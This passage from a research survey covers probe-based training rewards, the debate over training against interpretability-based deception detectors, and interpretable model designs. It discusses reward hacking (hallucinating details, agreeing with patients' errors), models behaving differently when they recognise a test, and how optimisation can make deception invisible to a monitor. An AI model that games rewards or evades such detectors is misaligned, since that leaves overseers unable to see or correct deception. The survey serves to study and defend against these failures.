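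The largest model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, although the model had used only text problems to make the repair. The noise was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation, so the damage was much easier to locate than a learned mechanism would be.

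Fan and colleagues describe the 27-billion-parameter model as improving over eight consecutive sessions. It withdrew its edit in five of them, and two of the three edits it submitted brought significant gains. The sessions show that repeated attempts can find better edits. But each session started from the original weights, with the original model as editor, so later edits did not build on earlier ones and no improved model edited itself.

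## Using internal signals as training rewards

To edit a model's weights, a developer must work out where to make the change. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response, and training adjusts the weights to raise that score. For mathematics and code, the score is easy to get because a program can check the answer or run the tests. Checking whether a biography is accurate takes a person or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for the number of responses that training requires. If a model's activations already contain information about whether its claims are true, a probe could supply the score instead.

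Many AI safety researchers object to using internal signals as training rewards because optimising a model against a signal can make that signal less informative. They hope to use probes and similar tools to check finished models for deception. How serious the risk is depends partly on how developers connect the probe to training.

### Four ways to use a probe in training

The most direct way is to put the probe's score in the loss. If L is the ordinary training loss, h is the model's activations and s(h) is a probe's score for some unwanted behaviour, training minimises

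L + λ s(h).

Backpropagating through the probe adjusts each weight to lower the probe's score, s(h), whether or not the model's text changes. Training this way puts the strongest optimization pressure on the signal.

A second design uses the score only as a reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training update for a response y is

A(y) ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the response and A(y) is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Suppose a probe for accuracy gives two responses scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so A is +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second, and training makes the first more probable and the second less. The formula doesn't contain the derivative of the probe's score, so the pressure on the signal is only indirect. But the activations still change as the weights do, and the probe goes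 on reading them.

Studies disagree about how much this indirect pressure matters. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review posted in July 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe penalty changed the probe's readings no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a penalty alone could make a probe less reliable.

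The third design runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes a response, the copy processes that text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design to train a model that writes practice tasks. It notes that the reward then depends only on the text and the frozen copy. The model in training therefore can't raise the reward by shifting its own activations. This design requires a second model in memory and an extra pass over every response.

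In the fourth design, developers retrain the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, and use it in the loss or as a reward. A refitted probe can follow changes in the model's representations, so its scores should stay accurate for longer. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda worries more about this design than about a fixed probe. After training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model, but repeated refitting pushes the model toward a state where no probe of that kind works. One commenter replied that if a refit succeeds, developers face the same risk as before, not a greater one. Nanda also guessed that refitting the probe would make training more effective, but in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments it made little difference to how honest the models became.

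A refitted probe can also predict the reward instead of supplying it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses one to predict how well Qwen3-4B will do on a problem, and training compares the actual reward with that prediction. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, and none of seven larger probes had a higher correlation. Training puts much less pressure on the model to distort this signal, because a higher prediction doesn't increase the reward.

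### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

The best-known experiment with a probe reward uses a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, February 2026) describes a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) and uses it to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT.

To get labelled examples for the probes, the team had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted about 5 million specific claims from the answers and checked them by web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%. The team treated the rest as unclear, including every claim on which two separate checks disagreed. The average answer contained 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

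With the trained probes, the method works in four steps.

1. A probe locates the names, dates and other checkable claims in Gemma's answer.
2. A second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination. On new data, if it scored one hallucinated claim and one supported claim, it would give the hallucinated one the higher score 94% of the time.
3. In a separate context, Gemma sees each flagged claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage that does so.
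4. Training rewards the passage according to the formula below.

reward = legibility × substance × probe score

The original Gemma grades whether the passage is legible and on topic. The probe score estimates whether the passage deals with the error correctly, with separate probes for corrections and retractions. Both probes use the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The formula multiplies the three scores, so a high probe score can't make up for an unreadable passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, a passage scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.65, while one scoring 0.1, 0.9 and 1 would receive 0.09.

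The team showed Gemma claims for which Gemini had found no support. Before training, Gemma kept 39% of them. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, whereas 69% of its retractions were right. Corrections are harder because they must supply the truth as well as identify the mistake. To stop the model from relying on retractions, the team added a constraint that pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Training lasted 360 steps.

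### What produced the 58% reduction

On 999 new questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, three effects together removed 58:

- The trained model made 10 fewer false claims when it answered without any help from the probes.
- Placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it prevented another 35. A model that has just corrected a date is less likely to build on the wrong one, and may become more careful in general.
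- The corrections and retractions themselves resolved a further 13, after subtracting the errors they introduced.

Only the first effect is a change in the model that lasts without the probes. The other two require running the probes alongside the model. The full result also relied on choosing the best of 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim.

Much of the gain came without reinforcement learning. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections placed in the answer, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the study, attributes 24.9 points of this to the corrections' effect on later text. Training and the choice among candidates therefore account for about 27 of the 58 points. Trained Gemma also reached 31% when the team kept the model's corrections out of the answer.

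The monitor limits what the system can do. It flagged 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor flagged, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The trained model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But in rare cases, repeated or severe corrections inside an answer made the rest of the text degenerate.

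Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools for both. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the model being trained could learn the mistake and the evaluation would count it as an improvement. The team audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Cost and baselines

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps. Their probe rewards cost $3,818, about 90 times less. These figures cover only the cost of computing rewards, not the Gemini labels that the probes needed first. The saving grows with each training run that reuses the probes.

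The team also compared the probes with Gemma's own grades. The untrained Gemma wrote 256 passages for each flagged claim. Either the reward probes picked the best one, or Gemma did by grading each from 1 to 10. The probes' choices dealt with the error correctly almost 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. This difference is the best evidence that the finding about Gemma's internals contributed to the result, because the activations contained information that Gemma didn't use when grading.

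A stricter baseline would be an ordinary reward model trained on the same Gemini labels. Such a model is usually a language model with a linear readout on its final activations, so it is already almost a probe, as a commenter on Nanda's essay observes. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe on existing features needs fewer examples and has less capacity to learn the wrong rule. It is hard to judge whether the probe needs fewer examples when the experiment used millions of labelled claims.

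### The probe after training

Goodfire's reward probes still worked on the trained model, though critics had expected them to become useless there. When Goodfire used the probes to choose among 32 passages, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same whether the probes were run on the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The monitoring probes, which played no part in the reward, also worked on the trained model.

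This means users don't have to keep a second copy of Gemma in memory. A developer could also reuse the probes for another round of training on this model without collecting new labels, but a different model would need new probes.

Using a frozen copy made the signal easier to preserve, because training never rewarded the model for changing the activations that the probes read. The result is therefore little evidence about what happens when a probe is part of the loss, or when a reward probe reads the model being trained. It also comes from a single training run. Goodfire calls it "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues accept that more optimisation could change the outcome.

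### Harder tests of probe rewards

Wong and colleagues tried a harder setting in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks in which the model could earn rewards by doing something its developers didn't want, and applied probes to its activations during training. One task was writing biographies. The reward increased with both the number of facts and their accuracy, so inventing details could increase the reward.

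Even with an improved design, the probe lowered the rate of hallucination on this task by only 9 percentage points, while a strong language-model judge that read the text lowered it by 86. On a medical task, where the model could gain by agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, the probe reduced the unwanted behaviour by 22 points, about as much as the judge did.

Wong and colleagues used a smaller model than Goodfire, trained the probe on different kinds of data and gave the model a reason to hallucinate, so their biography result doesn't contradict Goodfire's. But it suggests that a probe that works well in one training setup may fail in another, even when both target hallucination.

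The paper's results on a third task, coding, also show that a probe's accuracy before training poorly predicts its usefulness. The experiment used artificial monitors, made by randomly changing some of the correct labels. Monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real probes and judges that were at least as accurate.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives a separate reason to distrust accuracy as a guide to whether a probe will work as a reward. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the rewards for competing responses. If a probe gives every task a score between 0.70 and 0.71, the model learns almost nothing, however accurate the probe was on its test data. Developers can check for this before training by measuring how much the reward varies across the model's current outputs.

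Wong and colleagues also compared a penalty with screening, which drops flagged responses from training. A dropped response produces no update, so screening gives the model less information about the probe. Screening kept the probe's readings stable where penalties often didn't, but it didn't always stop the unwanted behaviour. Stronger penalties suppressed the behaviour more but were more likely to degrade the probe's signal.

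### The case against training on a detector

The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the main objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In his view, training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they rely on tools that analyse how the model produced that output to find out when something is wrong.

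The argument is strong because alarms can become rarer either when the model deceives less or when the detector misses more. Suppose a detector catches 90 of every 100 deceptive responses, and training on it reduces the number of alarms from 90 to 5. About 6 deceptive responses remain if the detector still catches 90% of them, but 50 remain if it now catches only 10%. The developer sees 5 alarms in both cases, and there may be no other sign of the deception when it isn't visible in the text.

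A developer who keeps the detector out of training can still use it to reject models. Imagine that 50% of training runs produce an aligned model, 40% produce a misaligned one that the detector catches and 10% produce a misaligned one that it misses. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is 10/60, or about 17%. Training on the detector would be preferable only if it made that chance lower. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not hold if the developer changes the setup after each failure.

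Some sceptics extend the objection to Goodfire's plan to split a training update into features and apply only some of them. A reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a February 2026 discussion, argues that this would help only if researchers understood every part of the update, because otherwise the pressure would move to the parts they don't understand.

### The case for experiments

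Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want. Rewarding good behaviour also favours behaviour that merely looks good, and developers accept this. Whether internal signals are worse in this respect is an empirical question.

Internal signals may also let developers train for goals that they can't specify in terms of behaviour. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can produce exactly the same text as one that would behave well anyway. A reward based on the text would be the same for both models, but a reward based on their internals might be higher for the second.

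Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training on internal signals. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on a model's internals, so it isn't clear that interpretability can serve as a final check. Interpretability is also a collection of tools, and damage to one need not affect the others. He would worry less about using internals to improve coding style than about using them to prevent deception.

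Critics in the same discussion object to the burden of proof, because they expect AI companies to adopt any method that seems to solve a commercial problem unless somebody has shown that it harms monitoring. Nanda considers research into such harm a high priority and thinks outsiders could do it even if the company selling the method did not. He adds that the research would also have to show that the lost monitoring ability was useful.

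### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models, but argues that another kind of AI could avoid the most obvious problem. He uses human compassion as an example. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even though they don't see or hear it. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to a belief, so it is roughly comparable to a probe connected to a reward.

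Byrnes suggests that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In a simplified version, b is a vector that represents the beliefs involved in a plan, d is a vector of learned desires, and the plan's value is

v = d · b.

Prediction errors update b, while rewards update d. An interpretability tool can therefore read b and influence the reward without the reward directly changing b. In a language model, the same weights serve both purposes, so a reward based on internal readings also changes what the tool reads.

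Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the tool. He soon corrected this, noting that rewards can still have an indirect effect by changing which plans the system repeats. He considers the approach worth studying but far from certain to work. One commenter suggested using gradient routing so that such rewards update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters or could feasibly be trained to have them.

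### Keeping an independent check

Critics who want to keep interpretability out of training argue that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still examine what produced it, first the written reasoning and then the activations. They say that training on the activations leaves no earlier stage to examine. They compare interpretability to a held-out test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so they can measure performance accurately.

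Tom McGrath, the chief scientist at Goodfire, acknowledges the conflict and proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, so probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are suitable. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so testing tools can use much more compute. For testing, McGrath suggests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

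The proposal works only if the two sets of tools can fail independently. McGrath acknowledges that many of the tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. He has more confidence in tools such as activation oracles because they can detect more complicated representations. He says the split is still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a leading model.

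RLFR didn't use such a split, since the same probes that supplied the reward also helped choose corrections afterwards. Its independent check was web search, which can establish whether a claim is true without using the model's internals. No comparable check exists for hidden intentions, so a held-out tool would matter much more there.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* responds to readers who condemned RLFR outright. Goodfire had just reproduced the method on its new training platform, Silico. The post argues that developers may train on an internal signal, and its main condition is that they keep other measures that are not correlated with that signal. Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same misbehaviour, or because training on one makes both less accurate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, also favours using some measures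 in training and choosing carefully which ones to keep for evaluation.

Developers could also keep the check independent by changing the order of training. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes that they train on interpretability last, with no capabilities training afterwards. They would evaluate the version from just before that stage and trust the new version no more than the old one. This protects the tools during evaluation, but developers would have to assume that the final stage introduced no new problems, since evaluating the earlier version can't show this.

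According to a further argument from July 2026, the risk depends on how deep the measured feature is. Training can change a superficial feature without much effect on anything else the model does, but it can't easily alter a feature the model uses in its ordinary work without making the model worse. The strength of the incentive also matters, because an unwanted habit that brings little reward is easier to train away than behaviour that helps the model with many tasks. On this view, developers should explain why their signal will withstand training better than the behaviour they want to remove.

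This would help explain why RLFR worked, because predicting factual text well probably depends on distinguishing true claims from false ones. But the argument needs a way to measure a feature's depth, such as how much the model's general performance falls when researchers ablate it.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The simplest useful measurement is to compare the original probe with a new one after training. If both work, the signal is still there. If only the new probe works, the information is still accessible but the original probe is out of date. If both fail, researchers need a different kind of tool to check whether the information is still there.

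*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how to make this comparison, and why accuracy alone can mislead. It studies models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that sometimes have no derivable answer. Before training, a probe could classify one type of problem as derivable or not with 99% accuracy, with positive scores meaning derivable. In ten runs where the model's honesty collapsed, the average score after training was between +22 and +27 for derivable problems and between +2 and +13 for the others. At the original cutoff of zero, the probe would label most problems of both kinds derivable. But it still scored a derivable problem above an underivable one 92–99% of the time, so moving the cutoff to about +18 would restore much of its accuracy.

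The readings changed a lot in those runs even though no probe supplied the reward. An experiment on probe rewards therefore needs a control model that receives the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Without one, researchers could attribute to the probe reward a change that any training would have caused.

Researchers could test McGrath's proposal by training on one tool and measuring how much accuracy several others lose. These should range from similar tools, such as a second probe at a different layer, to very different ones, such as an activation oracle. If the very different tools lose as much accuracy as the similar ones, the proposed split gives little protection and the critics are right to want to keep interpretability out of training. If the very different tools stay accurate on misbehaviour that researchers have confirmed by other means, the objection to training on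 one tool is much weaker.

An experiment could also compare all four designs on the same task with the same amount of training, since people disagree even about how to rank them. Nanda expects a probe to last longer when no gradients pass through it. A commenter on his essay guesses that gradients would be safer for other probes, because they would mainly damage the probe they pass through, while a reward might affect many. The experiment should include a language-model judge and a reward model trained on the same labels, because if either works as well as the probe, developers have no reason to risk damaging the internal signal.

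## Training models to be easier to interpret

Some researchers use what they know about why networks are hard to interpret to train models that are easier to interpret. This differs from rewarding a model based on its internals, which can improve its behaviour without making it easier to study. If findings take less work to obtain from models trained to be interpretable, and also hold for ordinary models, they could in turn improve interpretability tools and training methods.

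### Softmax linear units

An early attempt tried to stop neurons from taking on several unrelated meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function that an MLP applies to its neurons. If x is the list of the neurons' inputs, the new function is

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

The softmax weights add up to one, so raising one neuron's weight lowers the others'. If a feature uses one neuron out of four, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If a feature of the same length is spread over all four, with inputs (2, 2, 2, 2), the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the original length. This pushes training toward giving each important feature its own neuron.

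With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team then added LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, and the models matched ordinary ones of the same size.

Members of the team judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, they found one for 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones.

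LayerNorm also appeared to bring back the features that SoLU was meant to discourage. Because its output doesn't depend on the overall size of its input, LayerNorm can enlarge a spread-out feature that SoLU has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues checked a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm. Looking only at strong activations would miss this. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure.

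### Why complexity moves elsewhere

SoLU illustrates a general risk of training models to look simple on some measure. If a model needs complicated computation to predict well, training can move the complexity to a place the measure doesn't cover, such as weak activations, another layer or the exact strength of a feature. Similarly, when training penalised features for misalignment, the model learned to use other features instead.

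A researcher can test whether a measure of interpretability misses something important by removing everything that counts as negligible under the measure. If the model still works, the readable part accounts for most of its performance, but if performance collapses, the measure has missed something important. The fall in SoLU's performance without LayerNorm suggests that a measure may miss something important there.

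### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers leave less room for displacement because the constraint covers every weight matrix, including the token embeddings. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the largest weights in each matrix after each training update and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept progressively fewer weights over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

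An ordinary neuron can read from every channel of the residual stream, so a model can represent a concept as a direction spread across thousands of channels. If each neuron has only a few connections, it can't read or write such a direction, so training tends to concentrate each concept in a few channels.

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron, attention channel and residual-stream connection point an on-off switch. Switching a part off fixed it at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser then set the switches to minimise

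task loss + c · k,

where k is the number of parts left on and c sets the price of each part. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser used a smooth approximation.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its parts. At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

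### The quotation-mark circuit

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in four steps.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active at either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
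3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number. It matches the key at the opening mark, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies the value to the current position, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9, so Gao and colleagues think a researcher could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about doing this for a circuit that counts nested brackets, which has 283 connections to its six channels. They traced three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

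Even in these models, some parts of the circuits have other roles in ordinary code. Some features also carry information in how strongly they activate, so knowing when they activate doesn't fully explain them.

### The cost of weight sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units designed for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units do about 60 trillion.

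For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem a year later.

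### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work using simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some sparse models also did on the third. But the pruned circuits did not always reflect what the model was doing before pruning.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

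Another test used sentences with two names, where the next word should be "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Yet many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

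Normalisation is one reason pruned circuits can be so small. Removing most of a model shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes can have the effect that many had before. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits became much larger. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition says another reason is that pruning can remove a set of parts whose effects cancel, and recommends testing circuits with randomly or adversarially chosen removals.

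Drori replaced the removed activations with zeros, while OpenAI used averages, which may be more faithful. The post also criticises the pruning, not the sparse training. But the 16-fold difference depends on the pruning, so it needs checking with a stricter method.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

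By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in an OpenAI sparse model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small model. In a closer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, though most still have no reliable short description.

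### Sparse activations, pruning and modularity

Designers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest activations at each token. A language model described a sample of neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the sparsity rather than the extra width.

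Removing weights from a finished model takes less compute than sparse training, but it may not bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and then retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual classes had about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. They had slightly more nodes than the circuits in the original model. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's figure, which counts connections. However, Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models.

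Pruning made the classifier's weights more modular, meaning they separated more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Some researchers train for modularity directly. Brain-inspired modular training, for example, gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. But separate groups of weights may not perform different functions. In a study Zhang cites, training image networks to form clusters made the circuits for each class smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised.

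### Circuit condensation

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a newer method that takes an ordinary trained model and concentrates one behaviour in fewer connections. The method looks for the smallest set of connections that keeps task accuracy within 5 percentage points of the full model's and raises perplexity on unrelated text by no more than 5%. It works in rounds, training only a small low-rank add-on while the original weights stay fixed.

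1. The method estimates how much each remaining connection matters, using EAP-IG, and proposes to cut the weakest 30%. A cut connection carries the activation from a similar prompt with a different answer.
2. It trains the add-on so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities. Training on the right answers instead could teach the model a new way to do the task.
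3. It tests accuracy and perplexity on held-out data. If either fails, it undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the condensed circuits were smaller than those that EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing any weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from the training.

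The table shows the average reduction for each behaviour. The last three columns give the median accuracy of the model containing the circuit when it is intact, with the circuit removed, and with the same number of randomly chosen connections removed instead.

| Behaviour | Reduction in circuit size | Intact | Without circuit | Without random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7× | 99% | 52% | 98% |
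| Induction | 18.2× | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1× | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Python docstrings | 2.7× | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Guessing would give 50% on the indirect-object task, so removing the circuit eliminated the behaviour there as well.

Small circuits allow tests that are impractical on large ones. A circuit with 13 connections has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, and a computer can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and proved that 11 of them had no smaller subset that met the accuracy condition. Wang and colleagues could only sample subsets of their larger indirect-object circuit.

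The condensed circuit also has to describe the original model. On new examples, its answers matched the original's 96.5% of the time (median across runs). In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, it also predicted the original model's errors better than an equally small circuit from the unmodified model did.

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, though, the condensed circuit left out part of the known mechanism. Its 24 heads included 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. A search of the unmodified model returned a larger circuit of 61 heads, which included 25 of the 26. Condensation kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups, so a researcher who relied on the condensed circuit would learn less about how the original model compensates when its name movers are disabled.

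The computation inside the MLPs and the add-on may also have become more complicated without making the circuit larger, because the method treats each MLP as a single component and doesn't count the add-on. The 5% limit on perplexity did not fully protect general performance, since perplexity on a separate collection of Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%.

Condensing one behaviour did not make the other three easier to locate. Developers would therefore have to repeat the training for each behaviour they want to study, and they would need to know about the behaviour first.

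### How much legibility costs

Other designs are much cheaper than weight sparsity. For the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss as

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015,

where M is the MLP's width relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider offsets this. Whether the formula holds for large models is unknown, since the team fitted it to 35 versions of a very small one.

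*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a larger example, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. Just before the output, the model splits its internal vector into contributions from named concepts and a remainder, and each token's score is the exact sum of these contributions. Guide Labs used AI to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The concept module contains 4% of the model's parameters.

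In experiments covering a thousandfold range of compute, adding the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also reports that larger models relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder, the opposite of what displacement would cause.

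But this module makes only the last step readable. It shows that a concept raised a token's score, but not how the earlier layers produced that concept. Weight sparsity takes much more compute, but it aims to make those earlier steps readable too.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how models are designed, and reports interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. Such results show that a model can have some forms of interpretability with almost no loss of accuracy, but they don't show that this is true of a complete account of its computation.

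### Findings that carry over to ordinary models

The best example of a finding that carried over comes from the bracket-counting circuit. The sparse model has to predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. This is useful evidence that a circuit found in a readable model can help researchers predict a fault in ordinary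 ones. It doesn't prove that the dense models also use an average, since they could fail on long lists for another reason.

To connect the two kinds of model directly, the team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with small translators, called bridges, between their activations at every layer. The training rewarded good predictions even when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. The team then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

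Bridges could make the compute needed for sparse models more manageable if developers trained a sparse model only on text about an important subject, such as deception. The published experiments are preliminary, and a steering vector taken from the dense model might work just as well. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses less compute by extracting circuit components from an existing dense model instead of training a separate sparse one.

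Readable models can also help researchers test their tools. In the Sparse Transformer, researchers know which vectors each MLP adds to the residual stream, so they can check whether a tool recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues found that a transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for an SAE's. The transcoder still did better than the SAE after the team changed the transcoder's design so that it no longer matched the model's. This agrees with 2025 reports that transcoders beat SAEs on ordinary models, where researchers don't know the true vectors and so can't test the tools this way.

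### Whether ordinary neurons are readable enough

The 2026 results on neurons weaken the case for some of this training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If most neurons in large models already have one main role, as Cammarata argues, there is less to gain from designs that mainly aim to give each neuron a single meaning. The Sparse Transformer's advantage over dense models doesn't settle whether such designs would help with large models, because those dense models were tiny and Cammarata expects small networks to have coarser neurons.

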